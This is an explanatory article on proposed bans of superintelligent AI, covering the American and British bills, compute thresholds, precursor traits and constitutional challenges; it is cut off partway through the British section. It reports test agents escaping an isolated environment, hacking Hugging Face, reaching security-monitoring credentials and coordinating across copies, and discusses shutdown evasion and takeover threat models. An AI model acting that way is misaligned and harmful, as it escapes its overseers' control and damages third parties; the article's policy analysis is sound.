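# Banning AI that threatens human control: can such bans be defined and enforced?

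## What a ban on AI that threatens human control would forbid

Proposed laws and treaties to ban AI that threatens human control would forbid people to build or run AI systems that they could not later correct, stop or overrule. Campaign groups, some prominent scientists and a minority of legislators in Britain and the United States are asking for them. Most of the proposals target artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most fields. By most accounts nobody has built such a system yet, so legislators have to describe it in advance, in words precise enough for a court or an inspector to apply and broad enough to cover designs that nobody has thought of.

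### Two ways of losing control

The better-known danger is an AI system that overpowers the people in charge of it or escapes their control. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, the former British defence secretary Lord Browne argued that, unlike a nuclear weapon, which is an instrument, a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist a shutdown.

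This argument was about hypothetical machines until July 2026, when a real but much smaller case occurred. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their safeguards for the tests. The models were supposed to stay in an environment without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code for other developers. None of this served the tasks OpenAI had set them.

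The agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, then spent six days on site. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they reported that roughly 700 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to coordinate and pursued goals that none could have reached alone.

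People can reasonably disagree about how much this proves. OpenAI had lowered the safeguards on models assigned to hack, so a sceptic can blame poor laboratory security. But Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, which makes it harder to treat the breach as one company's mistake.

The other danger is that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any break-in. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through ordinary improvements in AI, adopted for ordinary reasons. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without them. A firm needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over that work, institutions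 depend less on people, even if people keep the right to vote. A state funded by taxes on AI companies, for example, has less reason to do what its citizens want. The effects also reinforce one another, since economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy.

Suppose a bank lets AI make its lending decisions, a ministry lets it decide benefit claims, and a newspaper lets it choose stories. Each step may be lawful and even sensible. No single application takes control away from anyone, so a prosecutor could not point to one system that broke the ban. Kulveit and colleagues consider limits on where institutions may use AI, but such limits cost money, and the more they cost, the more reason a firm has to evade them. A firm might, for example, keep an employee to sign whatever the system recommends.

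*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this hypothesis and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It finds that such accounts commonly assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose influence. That is a substantial assumption, since a ban would be an interruption, and a wave of strikes or a tax on automation might be one too.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute (an American non-profit behind much of the campaign for a ban), argues that increasingly capable AI would absorb power from people instead of granting it to them, according to Clark's (2025) summary in *Import AI 435*. This argument bears on both dangers. If he is right, a company or government that builds such a system to gain power would defeat its own purpose.

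### Where the law could draw the line

Nearly all AI is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both accepted and forbidden purposes. A bank can use a model to find a flaw in its own software, and a thief can use the same model to find the same flaw. Drafters of a ban must therefore choose how to define what it forbids. They can define it by what a system can do, what people use it for, what goes into making it, or what research leads to it. Each of these definitions permits some dangerous systems or forbids some harmless ones, and usually does both.

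The most direct way to define the banned AI is by capability, but the Future of Life Institute's own campaign has defined superintelligence in two different ways. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which announced the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. In the statement's preamble, it is AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" of them. A system that outperformed everyone at 60 per cent of tasks would be illegal under the first definition, while one that did so at 90 per cent could arguably be legal under the second. Somebody would also have to decide which tasks count.

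In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) proposed a narrower test, which would cover only systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the top human level. The systems he described lacked at least one of these, since some were highly capable but narrow, others were general but needed constant oversight, and others were autonomous but limited in scope. The test would not cover a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, however well it does so. It also leaves a loophole, because one company could sell a general and intelligent model and its customer could add the autonomy with a modest amount of code.

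Timing is also a problem, because testers can measure a capability only after someone has trained the system, and by then the system that the law was supposed to prevent already exists. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent by any of these definitions, so a ban based on these definitions would have missed the one large incident that its supporters cite.

Regulators are more familiar with bans on particular uses. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, forbids social scoring (rating people by their conduct and treating them worse for it) whatever software does the rating. An application usually has a seller, a customer and somebody it affects, so there is someone to complain and someone to fine. But a ban on uses can miss harm done during testing. OpenAI's agents did their damage in a test with a legitimate purpose, before any customer had used them. A list of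 forbidden uses also does little against gradual disempowerment if each use is acceptable by itself. A longer list can forbid too much. For example, a carelessly worded ban on AI in judicial decisions would cover the software that sorts the court's filings.

The third kind of line is based on inputs, above all compute. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI system, measured in arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal rule applies. The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above a threshold of 10^25 operations. A ban could also use a compute threshold, but prohibit models above it.

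A limit on training compute is attractive because a very large training run is hard to hide. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second need about twelve days to reach 10^25 operations, while a hundred of them would need more than three years. An inspector can count chips and measure electricity use during training, without having to guess what the finished model will be able to do.

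Compute thresholds are an imperfect test because the danger depends on what a system can do, while compute measures only the effort used to train it. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fall under a 10^25 threshold in a little over three years. A huge model that only forecasts the weather might exceed that threshold. A threshold also can't distinguish between models trained with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI attributes the July breach mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models. If scale here means training compute, a threshold low enough to stop the research model would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol as well. Training compute also doesn't reflect how many copies of a model are running, and coordination between copies was a large part of the problem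 in July.

Legislators can instead restrict precursors, meaning capabilities, resources or lines of research that they think lead to superintelligence. The American bill of September 2026, for example, would ban what one sponsor called "AI building AI", as Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports. The technical name is recursive self-improvement: AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. This kind of ban applies earliest, before there is a dangerous system to test, but it is hard to separate what it forbids from ordinary work. Engineers at AI companies use AI assistants to write code, find bugs and prepare training data, and it is not obvious when an assistant that helps an engineer becomes a system that builds its successor. Broad wording would stop routine programming, but if the wording is too narrow, a firm could escape the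 ban by keeping a human nominally in charge of each step.

The line a legislature picks also affects how hard the rule is to police. Policing involves verification, which is how parties to a rule find out whether others are keeping it, and enforcement, which is how they stop or punish known or suspected violations. Outsiders can at least try to count the chips in a data centre. To test a capability, they need access to the model, and to police research, they may have to read a company's code and internal messages. Compute is probably the easiest of these to check but also one of the weaker guides to danger, which is a good reason to combine it with another criterion.

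### Permanent, temporary or conditional

Laws that forbid the same system can differ a great deal in how the prohibition ends and in who has to prove what before work can start. A permanent ban ends only if legislators repeal it. A moratorium lapses after a fixed time or a stated event, and if it has an end date, developers need only wait. A conditional prohibition stays in force until somebody shows that the conditions for lifting it are met, so developers or their allies must make that case to everyone. Licensing allows the work, but only by those who have permission, which a company gets by satisfying one regulator.

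Signatories of the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* disagree about whether it calls for a ban. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed it, told Hardin that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban.

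Both readings are defensible, because the statement sets two conditions without specifying who could declare a consensus or what vote or share of public opinion would count as buy-in. If Lord Browne is right that no technical means of controlling such systems is in sight, a conditional prohibition would for now have the same effect as a permanent one. Legislators can also combine the two forms. According to Scripps News, the American bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on the most advanced other systems and a federal charter, in effect a licence, for the companies that build them.

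### From a pause to a prohibition

The campaign began with a much smaller request, for a temporary pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It did not define "more powerful". The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. The laboratories were to use the time to develop shared safety protocols, subject to independent audit. The letter also asked governments to track large pools of computing power, and it cited human cloning and changes to the human germline as examples of things that society had already paused. It gathered 31,810 signatures, but the leading laboratories did not pause.

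The October 2025 statement dropped the earlier six-month limit and asked for a prohibition with no end date. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the signatories. The institute's signature counts range from 71,390 on the statement's own page to 134,015 on its list of open letters.

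The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. According to Hardin, 64 per cent said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the existing unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5 per cent, which would include people with no opinion and people who want lighter rules than a ban. The 64 per cent figure better measures support for the statement, though it comes from a poll that the campaigners released themselves.

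The breach of July 2026 particularly influenced legislators' awareness of the risk, according to a Turkish news report, Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. The report also said that neither the American nor the British bill was likely to become law. More than 70 members of the two houses of the British Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the British bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

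### What people want instead of a ban

The heads of several AI companies now say they would accept a slower pace of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, set out this position, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported it that September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. (The frontier is the small group of most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) The news agency ANI's report on the essay that month described three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to go, and cooperation between governments. One advantage of pacing is that nobody has to define superintelligence first.

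Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down does nothing to address the threat of extinction, and that only a ban in every country would. He wants strong states to ban superintelligence at home and then use Western influence over the supply of chips to stop anyone else from building it, while other AI development continues. Whether slowing down would help depends on what people could do with the extra time. A few more years might be very valuable if researchers can learn to control such systems, but would only postpone the outcome if they cannot. The 2025 statement leaves room for either view, since its first condition makes sense only if a consensus on safety is at least possible.

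Others would let development continue under supervision. According to Scripps News, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government intervene when a model poses catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The camps overlap, as the Future of Life Institute itself joined an October 2023 letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. Someone who fears superintelligence can object that an auditor may wrongly approve a system. Defenders of supervision can reply that audits deal with models that exist, and that a regulator with access to those models would be better placed than a legislator to notice when one becomes dangerous.

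Finally, some people want few or no restrictions on development. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* grants the 2025 signatories their good intentions but calls the ban they propose misguided and potentially dangerous. Opponents commonly argue that a ban might prevent new medicines and economic growth, and that it would likely bind only those who obey it. Supporters largely accept that advanced AI could bring great benefits. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement, told Hardin that advances at the frontier could unlock solutions to major global problems. But the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who also signed, called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", arguing that controllable tools can deliver the benefits. How much benefit a ban would forgo therefore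 depends heavily on a technical question that is still open: how much of the hoped-for science specialised tools can do without systems as general and autonomous as those a ban would forbid.

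## The American bill to ban artificial superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would forbid anyone in the United States to build a superintelligent AI system, or a less capable system with any of six traits that its drafters regard as steps towards superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the bill on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

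The bill combines a definition by capability, a list of precursors and a compute threshold. The definition and the list determine which systems would be permanently illegal. The threshold determines which systems developers would have to stop working on while the government sets up a regulator.

### Superintelligence and its precursors

The sponsors define artificial superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either would be illegal. It is AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government". Both phrases come from the press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Under the second, a system that could seize power would be illegal even if it were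 hopeless at most other things. (A British bill relies on power over the state alone.)

The sponsors had narrowed the cognitive test by then. Their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's chatbots translate, write software and pass professional exams about as well as many people in those professions, so a prosecutor could have argued that they already met that definition. It is harder to argue that they meet the narrower test of exceeding people in most domains.

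Two judges could reach opposite verdicts on the same model if one compared it with the public and the other with experts. A frontier model may well outperform an average adult at most written tasks, but it would do much worse against a specialist in each field. This is true even in AI research, where the companies have every reason to push hardest. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says that outside evaluators found AI unable to make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

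No known system meets the bill's criterion of being able to disempower humanity. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took over servers at one company, which is far short of overthrowing a government. But nobody can test for this ability directly, so inspectors would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as hacking or avoiding shutdown.

The list of precursors covers lesser abilities of this kind and accounts for most of the bill's practical reach. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Del Schlangen, who criticized the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. The first of the six listed is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Others include the ability to evade shutdown commands, to carry out unauthorized cyberattacks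 and to improve the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*.

The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one forbidden trait, and deployment includes use inside a company. It would therefore cover accidents in testing, such as the Hugging Face breach, which a ban on particular uses can miss. But it would also make testing awkward, because a developer can learn whether a model can carry out a cyberattack only by possessing the model and trying it. A workable version would have to protect a developer that finds a forbidden trait, reports it and removes it.

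The cyberattack trait is also problematic because whether an attack is unauthorised depends on who gave permission, not on the software. A model that can break into a bank's network with the bank's permission can also do so without it. Read literally, the bill would cover any AI that is good at testing computer security.

### The pause, the new department and the penalties

The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI. The House version generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one they had not yet released. (Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model.) Models already on the market could apparently stay there, but read literally, the bill would stop developers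 from retraining them to remove a newly discovered danger.

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. It has no end date, so its length would depend on appointments and budgets as much as on science. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or try to shorten it by quickly appointing people who favour light rules.

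The department would be a cabinet-level body with a board of expert advisers. Companies would need its authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and its approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could order that a dangerous system be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. The sponsors also want it to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

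Penalties depend on a person's role:

| Who breaks the rules | What they could face |
|---|---|
| Company decisionmakers who act recklessly | Fines and up to 20 years in prison |
| Individuals outside any company who act recklessly | Fines and up to 20 years in prison |
| Employees who do not make the decisions | A 10-year ban from the AI industry |
| Companies | Loss of authorisation, forced dissolution and forfeiture of assets |

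The sponsors call the last of these a "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

In American criminal law, recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway. A prosecutor would not have to prove that an executive wanted to build superintelligence. Company documents could supply much of the evidence. For example, Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). If such warnings could help convict the people who wrote them, companies would have a reason to write fewer, and a regulator that relies on disclosure would learn less.

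The penalties for outsiders matter because some developers publish their models for anyone to download. A student who keeps a copy of a model with strong hacking skills has a system with a trait listed in the bill. Whether the student could go to prison would depend on what a jury thought the student knew.

### Does the ban already cover today's AI?

Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already run. It would ban any system that can automate AI research, and its sponsors say in their own press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen allows that people could debate what counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "greatly" does not apply to "automate". He also objects that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. Casar had told reporters that the bill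 targeted self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

The objection is strong, but it relies on a press release, which a court need not follow when it interprets a statute. A judge could decide that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, in which case today's systems are probably legal under this heading. Casar's statement in the same release supports this reading, since he spoke of "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". But if automating part of the process is enough, the ban would cover practices that are years old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

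Experts and companies disagree in much the same way about what counts as recursive self-improvement. CityNews reports that some AI companies use the term whenever AI contributes to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes it in its November 2026 *Technical primer* as full automation with no human intervention. A ban on recursive self-improvement would stop most of the industry under the broad definition but would currently stop no one under AISI's.

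Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as one recognisable event and in some sense is already under way. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. If a law banned automation above a set percentage, companies would have a reason to divide up tasks so that the count stayed low.

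### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on the other half of the clause, "greatly accelerate", comes from METR. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let them interview staff. METR compared the current pace of improvement in Anthropic's models with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

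Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that METR, in its report of 5 November, concluded that the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores showed an increase of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but warned that this number was very uncertain.

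If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, it raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. The figure is 1.24 times at the bottom of METR's range and 2.6 times at the top. A jury might well call 2.6 times a great acceleration and 1.24 times a modest one, and the evidence is consistent with either figure. METR added that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

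The clause also requires evidence of a system's capacity to accelerate research, whereas METR estimated how much a whole company had sped up while its staff used several models. Three of these were unreleased models whose training runs finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A prosecutor would have to show which of the models had the forbidden capacity. Staff who used the most capable model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

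METR's findings on automation favour the companies. Their staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, and people remained in control of the work. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. It found no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion. A system that is legal today under the strict reading of the bill might therefore not stay legal for long.

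An inspector would have trouble reproducing these estimates from outside. Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7 times, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was lower because it left out newer unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. A regulator would therefore need access to what companies use internally.

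The public can't fully check METR's work either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR's staff also disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make checking harder, but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable and would also apply in court, because a public trial over whether a model greatly accelerates research could reveal how to build one that does.

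### A narrower bill on self-improvement

The day after METR's report, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" to ban it, called the bill a priority for the new Congress and said it might win Republican support. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the bill he had already introduced with Sanders.

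That answer doesn't resolve Schlangen's objection. A skinny bill would be easier to pass because it would drop the cabinet department and perhaps the compute threshold, but it would then consist almost entirely of the part that is hardest to define. If Casar used the existing wording, the disputes about "automate" and "greatly" would remain.

He could use a number instead, and Anthropic's safety policy contains a model for one. According to Cotra, the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two conditions. Progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the acceleration is due to AI automating research, rather than to more compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic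 said only that it might do so soon. With a number, the dispute would be about measurements and baselines, which an expert witness can at least address, rather than about the meaning of "greatly".

A numerical threshold of this kind would still take effect late, because a company can exceed it only after the acceleration has happened. That is a serious weakness for people who fear that AI improvement could quickly become uncontrollable. A rule against giving AI certain tasks, such as designing a training run without human approval, would apply earlier, but inspectors would have to check that the approval was more than a formality.

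### How far the compute threshold reaches

The pause avoids these questions by counting the operations used in training. Its threshold of ten to the power of 25 is roughly the scale of GPT-4, and the European Union's AI Act uses the same number. By June 2025, more than a year before Sanders and Casar introduced the pause, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had counted more than 30 models trained at that scale. The threshold would have covered many developers, which is broad for a measure meant to stop frontier development, though it leaves out most academic projects and small companies.

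The threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, slightly less than a threefold improvement each year. The table shows how much less compute would be needed to train a system that takes 10^25 operations today if efficiency improved threefold or sixfold a year. The training times assume a hundred chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second.

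| Years from now | Operations needed at threefold a year | Time on 100 chips | Operations needed at sixfold a year | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 3.2 years | 10^25 | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 x 10^24 | 13 months | 1.7 x 10^24 | 6 months |
| 2 | 1.1 x 10^24 | 4 months | 2.8 x 10^23 | 1 month |
| 3 | 3.7 x 10^23 | 6 weeks | 4.6 x 10^22 | 5 days |

If training efficiency triples every year, then after three years a developer could train a system as capable as today's 10^25 models with about 4 per cent of the threshold compute. At the sixfold rate, it would need less than half a per cent. Just as importantly, the developer would need fewer chips, and a cluster of a hundred is much easier to hide than one of ten thousand.

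The bill partly addresses this by having the secretary of the new department adjust the threshold every year. This works reasonably well if efficiency improves at a steady, known rate. The secretary could cut the threshold by two thirds each year and still catch systems of about the same ability.

But the secretary would have to estimate the rate, and errors would compound. If the department assumed threefold improvement a year when the true rate was sixfold, its threshold would be eight times too high after three years. A company that made a large discovery and kept it secret would also be ahead of any published average. If METR is right that AI is speeding up AI research, past rates may be a poor guide to future ones.

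Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. A threshold of 3.7 x 10^23 operations would be just above the roughly 3.1 x 10^23 that OpenAI used in 2020 to train GPT-3, a model many people would now consider primitive. Far more universities and small firms could cross it, and many of their models would be harmless. A developer who had lawfully trained a model under the old limit might now need permission to fine-tune it.

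Adjusting the threshold cannot deal with improvements made after training, such as better software around a model or more computing time for each answer. In addition, the president would appoint the secretary, and an appointee who shared President Trump's view of regulation would have little reason to lower the threshold, whatever the engineers advised.

The precursor list is meant to cover systems below the compute threshold, since a system with a listed trait would be illegal however little compute went into it. Combining the two this way is sensible, but as the threshold became less effective, the ban would depend more on the list, which contains the vaguest words in the bill.

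### Vagueness and code as speech

Those words could also leave the bill open to a constitutional challenge. Under the due process clause of the Fifth Amendment, a criminal law is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives police and prosecutors so little guidance that they can choose their targets. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of a crime and then guess whether it was risky enough. Judges might have to make similar guesses about what "could lead to" superintelligence. No system is known to have become superintelligent, so there is no experience to show which traits lead to it.

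The government would have good replies. The Court in *Johnson* did not object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant did, and here a prosecutor could show the jury a real model and its test results. If the six listed traits are the only ones that count, a judge could also set aside the general phrase and look at the trait in question. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) the Court noted that a law is less vague if it punishes only people with a guilty state of mind, and that a business may be able to ask the regulator what a rule means. The bill requires recklessness for its prison terms and would create a regulator that businesses could ask.

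The outcome would probably depend on the defendant. A company that openly let an AI system design and train its successor would have a weak case, because courts are reluctant to hear vagueness complaints from people whose conduct a law clearly covers. A university laboratory that used a coding assistant to speed up its experiments would have a much stronger one. The department could strengthen the government's position by defining "greatly accelerate" in its rules. Until it did, companies would have only the wording of the statute to guide them.

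The other constitutional question is whether a ban on building or sharing AI restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. American courts first faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year earlier, another appeals court had gone further in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, ruling that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication, partly because it gave officials too much discretion. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court reached a new decision.

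Governments can sometimes restrict code even when it is protected as speech. Code also makes machines do things, and governments have more freedom to regulate what it does than what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted the program's function. The court applied an intermediate test, which requires the government to show that a rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden much more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court applied a test of this kind and, largely on national security grounds, upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market.

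A ban on large training runs would probably survive such a test, since running thousands of chips is much more like operating a factory than publishing a book. A ban on distributing a finished model is less certain to survive. A model consists mostly of billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument, so it has a weaker claim to protection than source code, but researchers do publish these numbers so that others can study them. The requirement to get approval before release would face the objection that succeeded for a time in *Bernstein*, so the bill would be safer with narrow criteria, short deadlines and quick review by a judge.

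The precursor concerning weapons design could raise a harder question, because a court might decide that banning a model for what it can tell people about pathogens targets the content of information. Content-based laws face a much stricter test. The government could answer that it is regulating a tool that designs weapons. Preventing a biological attack is about as strong an interest as a government can claim, but under the stricter test the government would also have to show that no less restrictive rule would achieve it.

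### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor of the House bill, called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda from the first day. Landes pointed out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that these are separate requests and that only the pause is temporary.

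Both bills were still in committee that month, the Senate version in the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House version in the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The bill's supporters will also face a hostile president. The day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override a veto, and most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote. Critics warn that slowing American development would make the country less competitive. To address this, the bill would make international agreements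 and export controls part of American policy, so that the work does not move abroad.

The elections gave little sign of what voters think about superintelligence. Communities voted on roughly 45 local measures about data centres, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, but Landes reports that people mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A member of Congress could reasonably take the results as support for rules on where companies build data centres, but reading them as support for prison terms for AI researchers would be a stretch.

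Casar's narrower bill makes more sense in this setting. Congress often passes contested measures by attaching them to spending or defence bills that a president is reluctant to veto, and a short ban on AI self-improvement would be far easier to attach than a plan for a new cabinet department.

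## The British bill that defines superintelligence by its power over the state

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it a crime in the United Kingdom to develop, deploy or operate an AI system that could overpower the British state. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he had already called on Parliament to make pursuing superintelligence illegal.

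ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would impose a permanent ban through a definition, a set of named precursors and some very broad criminal offences. Unlike the American bill, it has no compute threshold, pause or new department. The May 2026 draft has 42 sections and still contains some errors. For example, section 20 cites the wrong subsection when it sets the fine for an offence in section 13. By September the wording had changed slightly. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the definition with "capability" instead of the May draft's "capabilities", which probably makes no legal difference because British statutes normally treat the singular as including the plural.

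### Power over the state as the test

Section 3 defines a superintelligent system as AI that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

The definition does not compare AI with human intelligence, so a court would not have to decide whether the benchmark is the average adult or an expert, as it might under the American definition. A program could qualify by being superb at hacking even if it were useless at everything else, and outperforming every living chemist might not be enough to qualify.

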